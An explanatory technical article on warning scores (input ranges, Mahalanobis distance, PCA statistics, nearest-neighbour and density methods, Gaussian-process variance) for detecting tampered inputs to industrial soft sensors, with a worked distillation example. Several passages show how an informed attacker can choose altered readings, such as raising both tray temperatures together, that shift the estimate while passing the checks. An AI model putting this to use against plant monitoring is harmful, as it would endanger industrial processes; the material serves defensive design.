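# Predictive uncertainty and applicability-domain checks as warnings of manipulated soft sensor inputs

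## Soft sensors, manipulated inputs and warning scores

A soft sensor is a mathematical model that estimates a hard-to-measure process quantity, such as product impurity, from easily measured ones, such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates. Refineries, steel plants, polymer producers and cement works are the main users, according to a survey by Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*. The approach dates back to Weber and Brosilow's 1972 work on controlling a process through secondary variables, and the name became established in the mid-1980s.

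If someone deliberately changes a temperature reading on its way to the model, the estimate changes too, and an operator or automatic controller may act on the false figure. One possible defence is to compute, alongside each estimate, a score that grows when the readings look unlike the data used to build the model. Such scores include the distance of the readings from the training data, the variance that a Gaussian process (a model that gives a spread with every prediction) attaches to its estimate, and the disagreement among several models trained for the same task. These scores flag inputs on which a model may be unreliable. Detecting deliberate tampering is a different task, and an engineer who installs such a check needs to know how well it does this.

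### Training on paired readings and laboratory results

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors*, write the soft sensor as y = f(d, X), where X is the easily measured readings, y is the quality variable and d is unknown noise. Some soft sensors derive f from physical laws such as mass and energy balances, while data-driven ones use a general-purpose function that engineers fit to past plant data. *Multi-task and few-shot learning in virtual flow metering* (2023) lists two assumptions behind the method, that the readings carry information about y and that they arrive more often than measurements of y.

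Fitting f requires sets of readings paired with laboratory results for the same moments. The instruments produce far more readings than the laboratory produces results, so engineers commonly discard every row of readings without a matching result. They also delete outliers and rows with missing values. They then split the rest into a training set and a validation set, try a linear model first, and move to something more elaborate only if the linear model estimates poorly. Engineers install a model that passes validation in the plant's control system and compare its estimates with new laboratory results for a while before anyone relies on it.

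Linear models are common in practice. Kim (2014), in *Statistical Modeling Method for Efficiency Improvement of Industrial Processes*, cites a 2009 survey in which 15 Japanese companies had more than 400 soft sensors running on distillation and reaction processes. The most frequently used method was multiple linear regression, which chooses the coefficients by least squares, β = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Research has shifted towards neural networks, which account for nearly half of the data-driven methods that Lawrence and colleagues counted in publications from 2015 to 2023. Only 13 of the 534 publications in their breakdown by level of application reported industrial use, two of them with Gaussian processes, though Lawrence and colleagues warn that many real installations are never reported in journals.

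The sets of pairs are small. Kim used 297 stored samples from eighteen months of operation, plus the 30 newest, to relate impurity to 23 process variables for a soft sensor at the Oita plant of Showa Denko, a Japanese chemical company. A few hundred points cover very little of a space with 23 dimensions. Deleting outliers reduces the coverage further, because some of the deleted rows may record rare but genuine states of the plant. These gaps affect any check that compares new readings with the training data.

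### Why the estimate can rarely be checked in real time

The shortage of laboratory results makes a soft sensor slow to check as well as hard to train. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) notes that a plant can read temperatures, pressures, levels and flows every few seconds. Lawrence and colleagues give one sample per eight-hour shift, or one per 24 hours, as typical for a quality variable. *Semi-supervised Learning for Data-driven Soft-sensing of Biological and Chemical Processes* (2021) reports that the interval can reach a week in these processes, while disturbances that affect quality appear within minutes. With one estimate a minute and one laboratory sample a day, 1,439 of every 1,440 estimates have no laboratory value to check them against.

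The result may also arrive late. *Soft Sensor* (Funatsu, 2016) uses a simulated reactor as a case study, in which concentration measurements come every 30 minutes with a 30-minute delay, while temperature measurements come every minute without delay.

The effect of a wrong estimate before the next laboratory result depends on who or what uses it. At Oita the laboratory usually measured the impurity once a day, and the estimate went straight to a controller that adjusted steam flow, reflux flow (the liquid returned to the top of the column) and a temperature. The controller held the impurity close to its upper limit, since purer product takes more steam. Kim reports a 25.4 percent cut in steam to one of the two towers, which came from giving up safety margin. In such a system, a falsely low estimate would lead the controller to use too little steam to purify the product properly, and the next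 laboratory result might be hours away. A falsely high estimate would waste steam.

Even a laboratory result may not reveal altered readings. Plants commonly correct a soft sensor by bias updating, which adds a constant to bring its output closer to the latest laboratory value. If altered readings have shifted the estimate by a steady amount, the update cancels the shift, and the discrepancy looks like ordinary ageing of the model.

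### A running example

A small case makes the later calculations easy to follow. It is an illustration made for this text and describes no real plant. A distillation column separates a product from an impurity, and thermometers on two of its trays (the plates on which vapour and liquid meet) supply the readings x1 and x2. Both are standardised: subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation gives each a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their correlation is 0.9, so when one tray runs hot the other usually does too. The soft sensor is

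estimated impurity = 2.0 + 0.05 x1 + 0.05 x2 percent.

The estimate is 2.0 percent at average temperatures and 2.1 percent when both trays are one standard deviation above average. The sum x1 + x2 has variance 1 + 1 + 2(0.9) = 3.8 and a standard deviation of about 1.95, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points in normal operation. The difference x1 − x2 has variance 1 + 1 − 2(0.9) = 0.2 and a standard deviation of only 0.45, because the two temperatures usually rise and fall together.

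The correlation also affects training. Kim notes that least-squares coefficients become unstable when inputs are correlated. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance of each fitted coefficient is 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times what it would be with uncorrelated inputs and the same number of samples. The fitted model estimates the effect of both trays warming together much more precisely than the effect of one warming alone.

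### Manipulated inputs and the estimate shift

A manipulated input is a reading that someone has deliberately changed before it reaches the soft sensor. (Control engineers use "manipulated variable" differently, to mean a quantity that a controller is supposed to adjust, such as steam flow.) The definition does not cover changes to the training data or laboratory results. Such changes would corrupt the reference that every check compares new readings against.

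If x is the vector of true readings and a is the change, the estimate shift is f(x + a) − f(x), the output on the manipulated inputs minus the output on the true ones. The shift differs from the soft sensor's error, which also includes the model's error on true readings. In the running example, the shift is 0.05 a1 + 0.05 a2 at every operating point, but in a nonlinear model the same change can produce different shifts at different operating points. Computing the shift requires the true readings, so an engineer can do it in a test but not during a real attack.

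Manipulation is not the only cause of unusual inputs. Suppose x1 reads 3 while x2 reads 0. The first thermometer may have failed, or its calibration may have crept upwards over several months (instrument drift). The column may be running on a new feed that makes the first tray that hot, in which case the readings are correct but outside the model's applicability domain. Or someone may have changed the number. Manipulation differs from failure and drift in intent, because an attacker can choose the size, direction and timing of the change for its effect on the estimate. A score that depends only on the current x1 and x2 cannot detect this difference, since it has the same value in all four cases.

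Genuine process changes are frequent. Plants change operating conditions with product demand and raw material prices, and Kim mentions abrupt changes after staff replace a catalyst or clean equipment. *Semi-supervised Approach to Soft Sensor Modeling for Fault Detection in Industrial Systems* (2019) describes how switching operating modes changes the estimation error even when there is no fault, which leads to wrong fault assessments. Some changes leave the inputs looking normal. When a catalyst loses activity, for example, the same temperatures may correspond to a different concentration, so a check on the inputs alone would not detect the change.

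When estimates are poor, engineers already check the inputs for sensor failures, transmission problems, outliers, shutdowns and upsets. Lawrence and colleagues give this list, which does not include manipulation. An engineer who follows it will tend to find an innocent explanation for a manipulated reading, particularly a mild one.

### Warning scores and alarm limits

A warning score is a number s(x) computed for each input vector x. The check raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds a fixed alarm limit h. Two rates measure its performance. The false-alarm rate is the share of unmanipulated inputs that raise an alarm. Engineers can also count it by time, as the share of shifts or days without manipulation that contain an alarm. The detection rate is the share of manipulated inputs that raise an alarm.

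Neither the detection rate nor the false-alarm rate means much alone, because lowering the threshold h raises both. A check that always raises an alarm would detect every manipulation, so a detection rate should come with the false-alarm rate. It should also come with a description of the manipulation, since large changes are usually easier to detect than small ones. The unit of the false-alarm rate matters too, because at one score a minute, a rate of 1 percent per input produces about 14 false alarms a day.

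### Two kinds of attacker

An uninformed attacker changes inputs without considering the warning scores. An informed attacker knows the scores and their limits and chooses changes that keep the scores below those limits. The distinction comes from computer security. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), a study of detectors that guard image classifiers, distinguishes a zero-knowledge adversary, who is unaware of the detector, from a perfect-knowledge adversary, who knows its parameters and tries to evade both the classifier and the detector. The paper also describes a limited-knowledge adversary, who knows the type of detector and its training method but has no access to the trained detector.

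An attacker who is unaware of the check may still know the soft sensor well. The zero-knowledge adversary in that study works directly on the model it wants to mislead, and a former plant engineer could know a soft sensor's coefficients by heart without knowing that a check exists. It is prudent to assume that an informed attacker has full knowledge of both the model and the check, including its limit, because a limit that works only while it is secret no longer protects the plant once a configuration file leaks.

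*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) describes an adversary by three separate resources: knowledge of the system, the data the adversary can read, and the signals the adversary can change. The signals an attacker can change determine which input shifts are possible. In the example column, an attacker who can change all the inputs can move x1 and x2 together and preserve their usual relation. If the attacker can change only x1, a2 stays at zero, the shift is just 0.05 a1, and every change breaks the relation between the trays unless it happens to offset an existing difference. Assessors should state which readings they assume an attacker can alter, because the same check can be strong in one case and weak in the other.

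### Epistemic uncertainty and measurement noise

Warning scores based on predictive uncertainty require a distinction between two sources of spread. Measurement noise is scatter in the results themselves: two samples taken under identical conditions give slightly different laboratory values, and further training data does nothing to stop it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data near the input, which leaves several different models equally plausible there. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate the two with the law of total variance. If θ denotes the model's parameters, which the data determine only approximately, then

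Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, θ)] + Var(E[y | x, θ]).

The first term is the noise that would remain if θ were known exactly, and the second is the spread of the predictions across plausible values of θ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the noise in the example column has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points everywhere, and that the spread across models is 0.02 near the training data and 0.3 far from it. The total standard deviation is then 0.102 near the data and 0.316 far away. Near the data, nearly all of the total is noise, so doubling the model spread there to 0.04 would raise the total only to 0.108. A score built on the total would barely change, whereas one built on the second term would double.

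Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the textbook view that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes. The paper constructs a case in which the standard measure classes all the uncertainty as epistemic, yet no amount of training data reduces it. A plant can come close to that situation. If a controller kept the two tray temperatures moving together, another year of operation would provide no information about the impurity when they move separately. Only a deliberate plant test or a new instrument would provide it.

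Haußmann and colleagues count use outside the training domain as a source of epistemic uncertainty, but they add that whether the estimated uncertainty increases there depends on the method. For example, a linear model fitted to plenty of data can have a very small epistemic term even at temperatures the column has never reached, because the calculation assumes that the relationship is linear.

### Familiar readings and true readings

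The scores measure whether an input resembles the training data, or whether the model's prediction is well determined there, but the operator wants to know whether the input is true. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a closely related criticism of detection methods for image classifiers. A model trained only to tell cats from dogs may label an aeroplane with complete confidence, because it never had to learn what sets aeroplanes apart. In the paper's tests of 14 classifiers, with limits set to accept 95 percent of ordinary images, scores based on the classifiers' outputs missed on average more than 60 percent of the foreign images. Soft sensor scores share the problem of measuring something other than what the user wants to know. The error rates do not carry over, because soft sensors have far fewer inputs and predict a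 number instead of a category, and because nobody had tampered with the images in the tests.

Suppose the true readings in the example column are (0, 0), which give an estimate of 2.0 percent. If an attacker changes them to (1, 1), the estimate rises to 2.1 percent, which is one standard deviation of its normal variation. But the column often reaches such temperatures, and the training data contain many similar points. If the attacker instead changes the readings to (1, −1), each is still unremarkable by itself, but their difference is about 4.5 standard deviations from its mean. A check that accounts for the correlation should raise an alarm, even though the estimate is still 2.0 percent.

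## Setting applicability-domain limits on the inputs

An applicability-domain check raises an alarm on readings such as (1, −1) because they lie far from the training data. It needs only the inputs and the training data, so an engineer can add it to any soft sensor, whatever model the sensor uses. Chemists developed the idea to find out where a model is likely to be wrong, and most methods for choosing and tuning a domain still serve that purpose.

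### From chemical regulation to soft sensors

Chemists use quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models to predict a property of a molecule, such as its toxicity, from its structure. In November 2004 the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of industrialised countries, agreed on the information that should accompany a QSAR model when a regulator considers it. *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) lists "a defined domain of applicability" as part of that information. The OECD included it because these models simplify, so they make reliable predictions only for certain chemical structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action. The principles did not prescribe how to draw the domain's boundary and recommended further work on it.

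The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) later set out four principles for judging a single prediction. The input must be correct, the substance must fall within the model's applicability domain, the prediction must be reliable, and the outcome must suit its purpose. Correct input and domain membership are separate requirements. An assessor has time to check a molecule's structure, but there is usually no independent record of what a soft sensor's input readings should be.

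From a questionnaire survey of industry, Kano and Fujiwara (2013) identified soft sensor reliability as one of three practical issues. Researchers at the University of Tokyo had by then borrowed the applicability domain from chemistry. *Relationships between applicability domain and accuracy of prediction of regression models* (Kaneko, Arakawa and Funatsu, 2009) measured how prediction error grows with distance from the mean of the training data and from the nearest training sample. It reported better fault detection in soft sensors than with a traditional method.

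These faults were mainly in analysers, the instruments that measure the quality variable directly. A soft sensor can check an analyser, but when the two disagree, either the analyser has failed or the plant has moved into a state where the model is inaccurate. Kaneko and Funatsu (2013), in *Applicability domain of soft sensor models based on one‐class support vector machine*, separated these causes by using a measure of data density to predict the size of the model's error. A large disagreement probably means the analyser has failed if the readings are close to the training data, but it is unsurprising if they are far from it.

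This work was designed to predict model error and detect faults, not tampering, and its reasoning depends on the input readings being true. If someone alters the readings but keeps them inside the domain, the predicted error will be small and the disagreement with the analyser will be large, so an engineer who follows the rule will wrongly suspect the analyser.

Checks on the inputs can miss many cases even of model error. Okada, Kaneko and Funatsu (2012), in *Development of a model selection method*, studied a distillation column with 19 input variables at Mitsubishi Chemical's Mizushima works. They labelled data as abnormal when the error of their main model differed by more than 0.3 from that of a regularly updated one. They trained classifiers on records from 2002 and 2003 to recognise abnormal data from the inputs, and tested them on the next three years. The classifiers detected between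 47.7 and 58.0 percent of the abnormal data, while the spread among several predictions, a form of ensemble disagreement, detected 77.3 percent.

### Input ranges

The simplest domain is a separate range for each reading. The check raises an alarm if any reading x_j falls below its lower limit l_j or above its upper limit u_j. Engineers can set the limits at the smallest and largest training values, or at percentiles, which depend less on a few extreme samples. If the readings in the example column are normally distributed, 99 percent of each reading's values lie between −2.58 and 2.58.

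Range checks are easy to explain to an operator because each alarm identifies the instrument that caused it. But false alarms become more frequent as instruments are added. With 23 independent readings, each with a 99 percent range, about 21 percent of ordinary inputs would contain at least one reading outside its range (1 − 0.99²³). To reduce that to about 1 percent, an engineer would need to widen each range to about ±3.5 standard deviations.

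The blind spot is the relation between readings. Even (2.5, −2.5), a far more extreme case than (1, −1), passes both range checks.

### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance takes correlation into account. If μ is the mean of the training inputs and S their covariance matrix, the squared distance of an input x is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ).

For the example column, with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, this becomes

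D² = (x1² − 1.8 x1 x2 + x2²) / 0.19.

When p inputs follow a joint normal distribution with known mean and covariance, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom. For two inputs, the 99 percent limit is −2 ln(0.01), or 9.21.

Suppose the true readings are (0, 0) and an attacker changes them to (1.5, 0). Then D² = 2.25/0.19 = 11.84, which exceeds the limit, so the check raises an alarm even though each reading is well within its own range. If the attacker changes both readings to 1.5 instead, D² = (2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25)/0.19 = 2.37, and the input passes. This undetected change shifts the estimate from 2.0 to 2.15 percent, twice as far as the detected change, which shifts it to 2.075 percent.

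The soft sensor adds the two readings together, and their sum is also the combination that varies most in normal operation. The limit therefore allows the largest shifts in the direction that changes the estimate most. A later section gives the largest shift that such a limit allows.

In practice μ and S are estimated from a finite sample, which makes the chi-squared limit slightly too tight. The exact limit for a new input is p(n + 1)(n − 1)/(n(n − p)) times the 99 percent point of an F distribution with p and n − p degrees of freedom, where n is the number of training samples. With 50 samples and two inputs, the exact limit is 10.57. Using the chi-squared limit of 9.21 instead would raise the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent.

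The check becomes less sensitive to a change in any one input as the number of inputs grows. With 23 inputs, the chi-squared limit rises to 41.6. In normal operation, the other 22 readings contribute 22 to D² on average, so a reading that is uncorrelated with the rest would have to be about 4.4 standard deviations from its mean to raise an alarm, compared with 2.58 if it had its own limit. A change to a correlated reading is easier to detect because it also breaks that reading's relation to the others.

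Mahalanobis distance also treats the training data as a single elliptical cloud. Suppose the column ran in two modes instead, with readings close to (−1, −1) in one and (1, 1) in the other. The mean would be (0, 0), and D² would be zero there even though the column never settles in that state. Curved relations between readings cause similar errors.

### Hotelling's T² and squared prediction error

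Many plant readings are so strongly correlated that S is nearly singular. Its inverse then magnifies tiny differences between instruments, and ordinary noise can make D² large. Principal component analysis (PCA) can avoid this problem. It replaces the readings with uncorrelated combinations of them, the principal components, ordered by decreasing variance, and an engineer keeps the first few and treats the rest as a residual. Control engineers use PCA in multivariate statistical process control, where they set limits around the normal condition of a process and look for data beyond them.

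Let the columns of P be the directions of the retained components, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. For centred inputs the component scores are t = Pᵀx, and the two statistics are

T² = Σ t_a² / λ_a and SPE = ‖x − P Pᵀ x‖².

Hotelling's T² measures how far the input lies from the mean along the retained components. The squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far the input departs from the pattern those components describe. The "prediction" is PCA's reconstruction of the readings, not the soft sensor's estimate.

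In the example column the first component is (x1 + x2)/√2, with a variance of 1.9, and the second is (x1 − x2)/√2, with a variance of 0.1. The first accounts for 95 percent of the total variance. Keeping only the first component gives T² = (x1 + x2)²/3.8 and SPE = (x1 − x2)²/2. The 99 percent limit is 6.63 for T² and 0.1 × 6.63 = 0.66 for SPE.

| Check | 99% limit | Input (1.5, 0) | Input (1.5, 1.5) |
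|---|---|---|---|
| Range of each reading | ±2.58 | passes | passes |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 9.21 | 11.84, alarm | 2.37, passes |
| T², one component | 6.63 | 0.59, passes | 2.37, passes |
| SPE | 0.66 | 1.13, alarm | 0, passes |
| Estimate shift from (0, 0) | none | 0.075 points | 0.15 points |

The two statistics split the Mahalanobis distance into parts. Dividing the SPE of (1.5, 0) by the residual variance of 0.1 gives 11.25, and adding its T² of 0.59 gives 11.84. From the split, an engineer can see that (1.5, 0) breaks the usual relation between the trays but is otherwise unremarkable. The point (1.5, 1.5) fits the relation perfectly and represents a column that is only warmer than average.

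Using both limits at 99 percent gives a combined false-alarm rate of about 2 percent in this example. Raising each to 99.5 percent lowers the combined rate to 1 percent and moves the limits to 7.88 and 0.79, which changes none of the outcomes. When the residual contains several components, SPE no longer follows a simple chi-squared distribution. A practical alternative is to set the SPE limit at a percentile of the values from normal data not used to fit the PCA.

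An engineer who monitored only T² would miss (1.5, 0) and would rate it as more normal than (1.5, 1.5). SPE has the opposite weakness, since any change along the retained components leaves it at zero. It also adds up all residual directions without scaling them, so ordinary scatter in a noisy direction can hide a significant change in one that normally varies little. Both statistics also depend on the number of components retained. If the engineer kept both components here, SPE would be zero for every input and T² would equal D².

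### Nearest-neighbour distance

Instead of measuring from the mean, an engineer can measure from the closest training samples. The score is the average distance to the k nearest,

d_k(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − x_(i)‖,

where x_(1) to x_(k) are those neighbours. To set a limit, the engineer computes the same score for every training sample against the others and takes a high percentile. For example, *Quantitative Structure Retention-Relationship Modeling*, a study of molecules, uses five neighbours and the 95th percentile. A 99 percent limit needs more data, because only three of 300 training samples lie above it and a few unusual samples can move it considerably.

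For the column with two operating modes, this score correctly raises an alarm at the input (0, 0). That point is about 1.4 from the centre of each cluster, far more than the usual distance between neighbours within a tight cluster.

The method is less reliable when the density of the data varies, because samples at the sparse edges have distant neighbours and determine the limit for the whole domain. Ordinary Euclidean distance also ignores correlation. In the original example, with a few hundred training samples, (1.5, 0) can fall on either side of a 99 percent limit, depending on which samples happen to lie at the edges. Rescaling the inputs by their covariance before computing distances reduces this problem. The local outlier factor addresses uneven density by comparing a point's distance to its neighbours with those neighbours' distances to their own neighbours.

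Distances also become less informative as the number of inputs grows. With 23 independent standardised inputs, two random samples are typically about 6.8 apart. Moving one reading by two standard deviations raises the typical distance only to about 7.1, well within normal variation. Manipulated readings that repeat a training sample receive a low score, however wrong they are for the current state of the plant.

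### Data density and one-class support vector machines

A density estimate uses all the training samples and gives nearby ones more weight. With a Gaussian kernel, K(x, x_i) = exp(−γ‖x − x_i‖²), the average of K over the training samples is high where the samples are plentiful and falls towards zero far from them. The alarm limit is a low percentile of the density on normal data.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) learns a boundary around the data from similar ingredients. Kaneko (2024), in *Evaluation and Optimization Methods for Applicability Domain Methods and Their Hyperparameters*, gives its output as

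f(x) = Σ α_i K(x_i, x) − b,

where training determines the weights α_i and the offset b. Only some samples receive a nonzero weight. The input is inside the domain when f(x) is at least zero, so −f(x) can serve as a warning score. A setting called ν controls roughly what fraction of the training samples end up outside, and ν = 0.01 corresponds approximately to a 99 percent limit. Kaneko and Funatsu used this output as their distance measure in 2013 and reported that it outperformed traditional measures on industrial data.

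Both methods can follow curved or separate regions, but the result depends heavily on the kernel width, which γ controls. In the earlier example of two tight clusters at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with equal numbers of samples, the average kernel value at γ = 2 is about 0.5 at the centre of a cluster and 0.02 at (0, 0), so the gap is clearly visible. At γ = 0.125 the values are about 0.68 and 0.78, so the empty point between the clusters appears denser than their centres. Kaneko chooses γ from a range that includes both values by maximising the variance of the kernel values between samples.

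Combining several domains does not necessarily help. *FLiP-Z by Zimeck*, a 2026 tool for assessing potential fungicides, applies four checks: input ranges, two distances to the mean that ignore correlation, and probability density. It places a molecule outside the domain only if at least three of the checks do. With 99 percent limits on the example column, only the density check would flag (1.5, 0), so a rule like this would miss the broken correlation.

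### How researchers compare methods and settings

The boundary of an applicability domain cannot be set from the training inputs alone, so tuning a domain method requires an external standard. Kaneko uses the prediction error of the soft sensor or other model. His procedure first predicts each sample with models trained without it. For each candidate domain, it then sorts the samples from most to least familiar and adds them one at a time, computing the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of all included samples after each addition. A good domain keeps this error low as more samples are added, so the procedure selects the domain with the smallest area under the curve of RMSE against the share of samples included.

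Kaneko compared 110 combinations of method and setting on eight data sets of molecules, materials and tablet spectra, and no single combination was best on all of them. Nearest-neighbour distance performed best on all four molecular sets, with k ranging from 3 to 30. The local outlier factor performed best on one set of materials, and the one-class SVM on the other three sets, with ν at 0.02, 0.13 and 0.43.

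The value of 0.43 places roughly 43 percent of the training samples outside the boundary f(x) = 0. This does not harm the comparison, which depends only on the order of the scores. But an engineer who used the boundary as an alarm limit would get alarms on nearly half of ordinary inputs, so the limit needs to be chosen separately from the score.

*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) makes a broader comparison. Vaccine production at the drug company GSK, where a model predicts yield from fermenter readings such as temperature and dissolved oxygen, motivated the work. The tests used five public data sets on house prices, building energy, abalone and wine rather than fermenter data, with several types of regression model. The main measure is coverage, the share of test points that a domain can include,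 starting with the most familiar, before the average error exceeds a threshold.

The spread of an ensemble's predictions had the highest average coverage of the measures applied across all the regression models, at 62.1 percent. Among measures that use only the inputs, leverage (a rescaled Mahalanobis distance) averaged 47.9 percent and the mean distance to five neighbours 46.1 percent. Coverage varied widely between datasets, so an engineer cannot infer from the averages which measure will do better on a particular column. Leverage covered 67.6 percent of the California housing data, compared with the ensemble's 47.8 percent, but only 26.7 percent of the building energy data.

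*LogPpred*, a 2026 model of how compounds divide between oil-like solvents and water, follows the same standard. It uses software that favours a domain if the domain covers enough of the data and errors are larger outside it than inside. In *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*, Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) tested whether a domain can also show where a model's uncertainty estimates are unreliable. They divided molecules with a nearest-neighbour domain and found that in most cases the stated uncertainties matched the actual errors less well outside it. This is a reason to keep a domain limit even when a soft sensor reports its own uncertainty.

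### Why a domain tuned to model error may miss tampering

For a linear soft sensor, the link between the distance D and model error is exact. Errors in the least-squares coefficients give the estimate at x a variance of σ²(1/n + D²/(n − 1)), where n is the number of training samples and σ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. With n = 101 and σ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.036 percentage points at (1.5, 0) and 0.018 at (1.5, 1.5), so ranking (1.5, 0) as the riskier input is correct for model error. But the 0.018 applies only if both trays are really at 1.5. If the true readings are (0, 0), the manipulation makes the estimate wrong by 0.15, however accurate the model is at the false readings.

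The same alarm can also be correct for one purpose and false for the other. If a new feed takes the column into a state where the soft sensor performs badly, an alarm is correct for a domain meant to predict error but false for a check meant to detect tampering. Tuning on ordinary error favors domains that are sensitive to such states. If these states are common, the engineer has to raise the limit to keep false alarms tolerable, and smaller manipulations will go undetected.

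Tests on ordinary data also provide little evidence about combinations of readings that the plant never produces. A domain could rank all the normal samples perfectly by error and still place its boundary badly in the empty space around them, where some manipulated inputs fall. Anomaly detection researchers use a more suitable standard. *A Comparative Evaluation of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms for Multivariate Data* (2016) tests detectors on data with known anomalies and scores each detector by how highly it ranks them. For tampering, the engineer would alter some inputs on purpose and compare detection rates at the same false-alarm rate.

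The choice of readings to include may also differ. Suppose the example column has a third thermometer, x3, whose correlation with each of the other two is 0.9. The soft sensor does not use x3 because it adds almost nothing to the estimate, and tuning on model error gives little reason to include it in the domain. But if an attacker changes x1 and x2 to 1.5 and cannot change x3 from 0, the squared Mahalanobis distance of the three readings is 16.07. This exceeds the 99 percent limit of 11.34 for three inputs, so a domain that includes x3 detects the manipulation that passed every check in the table.

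## Using Gaussian-process variance as a warning

A Gaussian-process soft sensor provides a variance with every estimate. This variance rises as the readings move away from the training data, so it can serve as a warning score. Like nearest-neighbour distance, it depends on how close the training samples are, but its scale for closeness comes from fitting the quality variable.

### The kernel and the two equations

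Unlike linear regression, which estimates the coefficients of a fixed form, Gaussian-process regression leaves the form of the relationship open. It treats the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal random variables, so knowing some of the values narrows down the others. Rasmussen and Williams's chapter *Regression* (2006), from the textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, gives the standard treatment.

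The engineer chooses a mean for the function, usually zero after centring the outputs, and a kernel k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

The signal variance σ_f² is the variance of the function before the model uses any data. The length scale ℓ is roughly how far an input must move before the function can change much. The noise variance σ_n² is the variance of laboratory results around the function.

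Let y hold the n training outputs, K the kernel values between all pairs of training inputs, and k(x) the kernel values between a new input x and each training input. The estimate m(x) and its variance v(x) are

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = σ_f² − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k(x).

The estimate is a weighted sum of the training outputs. The variance v(x) is σ_f² minus a term that reflects how much the training data determine the function at x. It is near zero close to many samples and near σ_f² far from all of them. Because v(x) covers only epistemic uncertainty, the engineer adds σ_n² to it when predicting a new laboratory result.

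The training outputs y appear only in the first equation. With the kernel settings fixed, multiplying every training output by 100 would multiply every estimate by 100 and leave every variance unchanged. The variance depends only on where the new input lies relative to the training inputs, so it works as a novelty score for that input.

In practice the outputs do have an indirect influence, because engineers usually choose the settings by maximising the log marginal likelihood,

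log p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ_n² I| − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term rewards settings that fit the outputs, and the second penalises settings flexible enough to fit almost anything. Neither measures how well v(x) separates altered readings from true ones.

### A two-point example

Suppose a soft sensor has one input and two training samples, with output 0 at input 0 and output 1 at input 2. Let ℓ = 1, σ_f² = 1 and σ_n² = 0.01. The kernel value between the two training inputs is exp(−2), or 0.135. Midway, at input 1, the kernel value with each training input is exp(−0.5), or 0.607. Because these two values are equal, the variance formula simplifies to

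v(1) = 1 − 2(0.607²)/(1.01 + 0.135) = 0.36.

The variance at each training input is about 0.010, close to the noise variance of the one measurement taken there. The table also gives the variance for a length scale of 3, with the other settings unchanged.

| Input | Estimate (ℓ = 1) | Variance (ℓ = 1) | Variance (ℓ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.012 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
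| 4 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an alarm limit of 0.1 and a true input of 0, an attacker who changes the input to 1 shifts the estimate by 0.53, and the check raises an alarm at ℓ = 1. Changing the input to 2 shifts the estimate by 0.99, almost the whole range of the training outputs, but the variance does not change. Low variance is appropriate at input 2 because the training data include a measurement there. However, the variance formula assumes that the input reading is correct, so it does not account for the manipulation.

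If the second training output had been 100, the same change would have shifted the estimate by about 99, again with no change in variance. A low variance therefore doesn't limit how far the estimate can shift. Setting such a limit requires proven robustness bounds, which a later section covers.

Extreme inputs are a poor choice for the attacker here. By an input of 10, the kernel values are practically zero, so the estimate has returned to the prior mean of 0 and the variance is at its maximum.

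### Length scales and irrelevant inputs

A longer length scale makes distant samples more informative about each other, so the variance rises more slowly between and beyond them. At ℓ = 3, the variance at the midpoint of the example is 0.012, barely above its value at the training inputs, and a limit of 0.1 no longer flags it. Long length scales are correct when the relationship is smooth. The impurity in the example column is an exactly linear function of two temperatures, so a squared-exponential kernel fitted to its data would tend to have length scales much larger than the normal range of the readings. The variance would then stay low even in regions where the column has seldom operated.

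An engineer who knows that the relationship is linear can use a linear kernel, which turns the Gaussian process into Bayesian linear regression. If the prior on the coefficients is vague, the variance equals the least-squares variance given earlier, which rises with Mahalanobis distance. A limit on the variance therefore flags the same inputs as a limit on that distance.

The type of kernel matters as well as its settings. Abusnina (2014) reviewed published Gaussian-process soft sensors in *Gaussian Process Adaptive Soft Sensors and their Applications in Inferential Control Systems*, a thesis with the chemical company Evonik, and found that they all used the squared-exponential kernel. In the thesis's comparison, Matérn kernels, which assume rougher functions, gave more accurate estimates, particularly on clean data. They also change the warning score. With a Matérn kernel of smoothness 3/2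 and the same ℓ = 1, the variance midway between the two training points is 0.59 instead of 0.36.

With several inputs, engineers often give each input x_j its own length scale ℓ_j:

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−½ Σ (x_j − x′_j)² / ℓ_j²).

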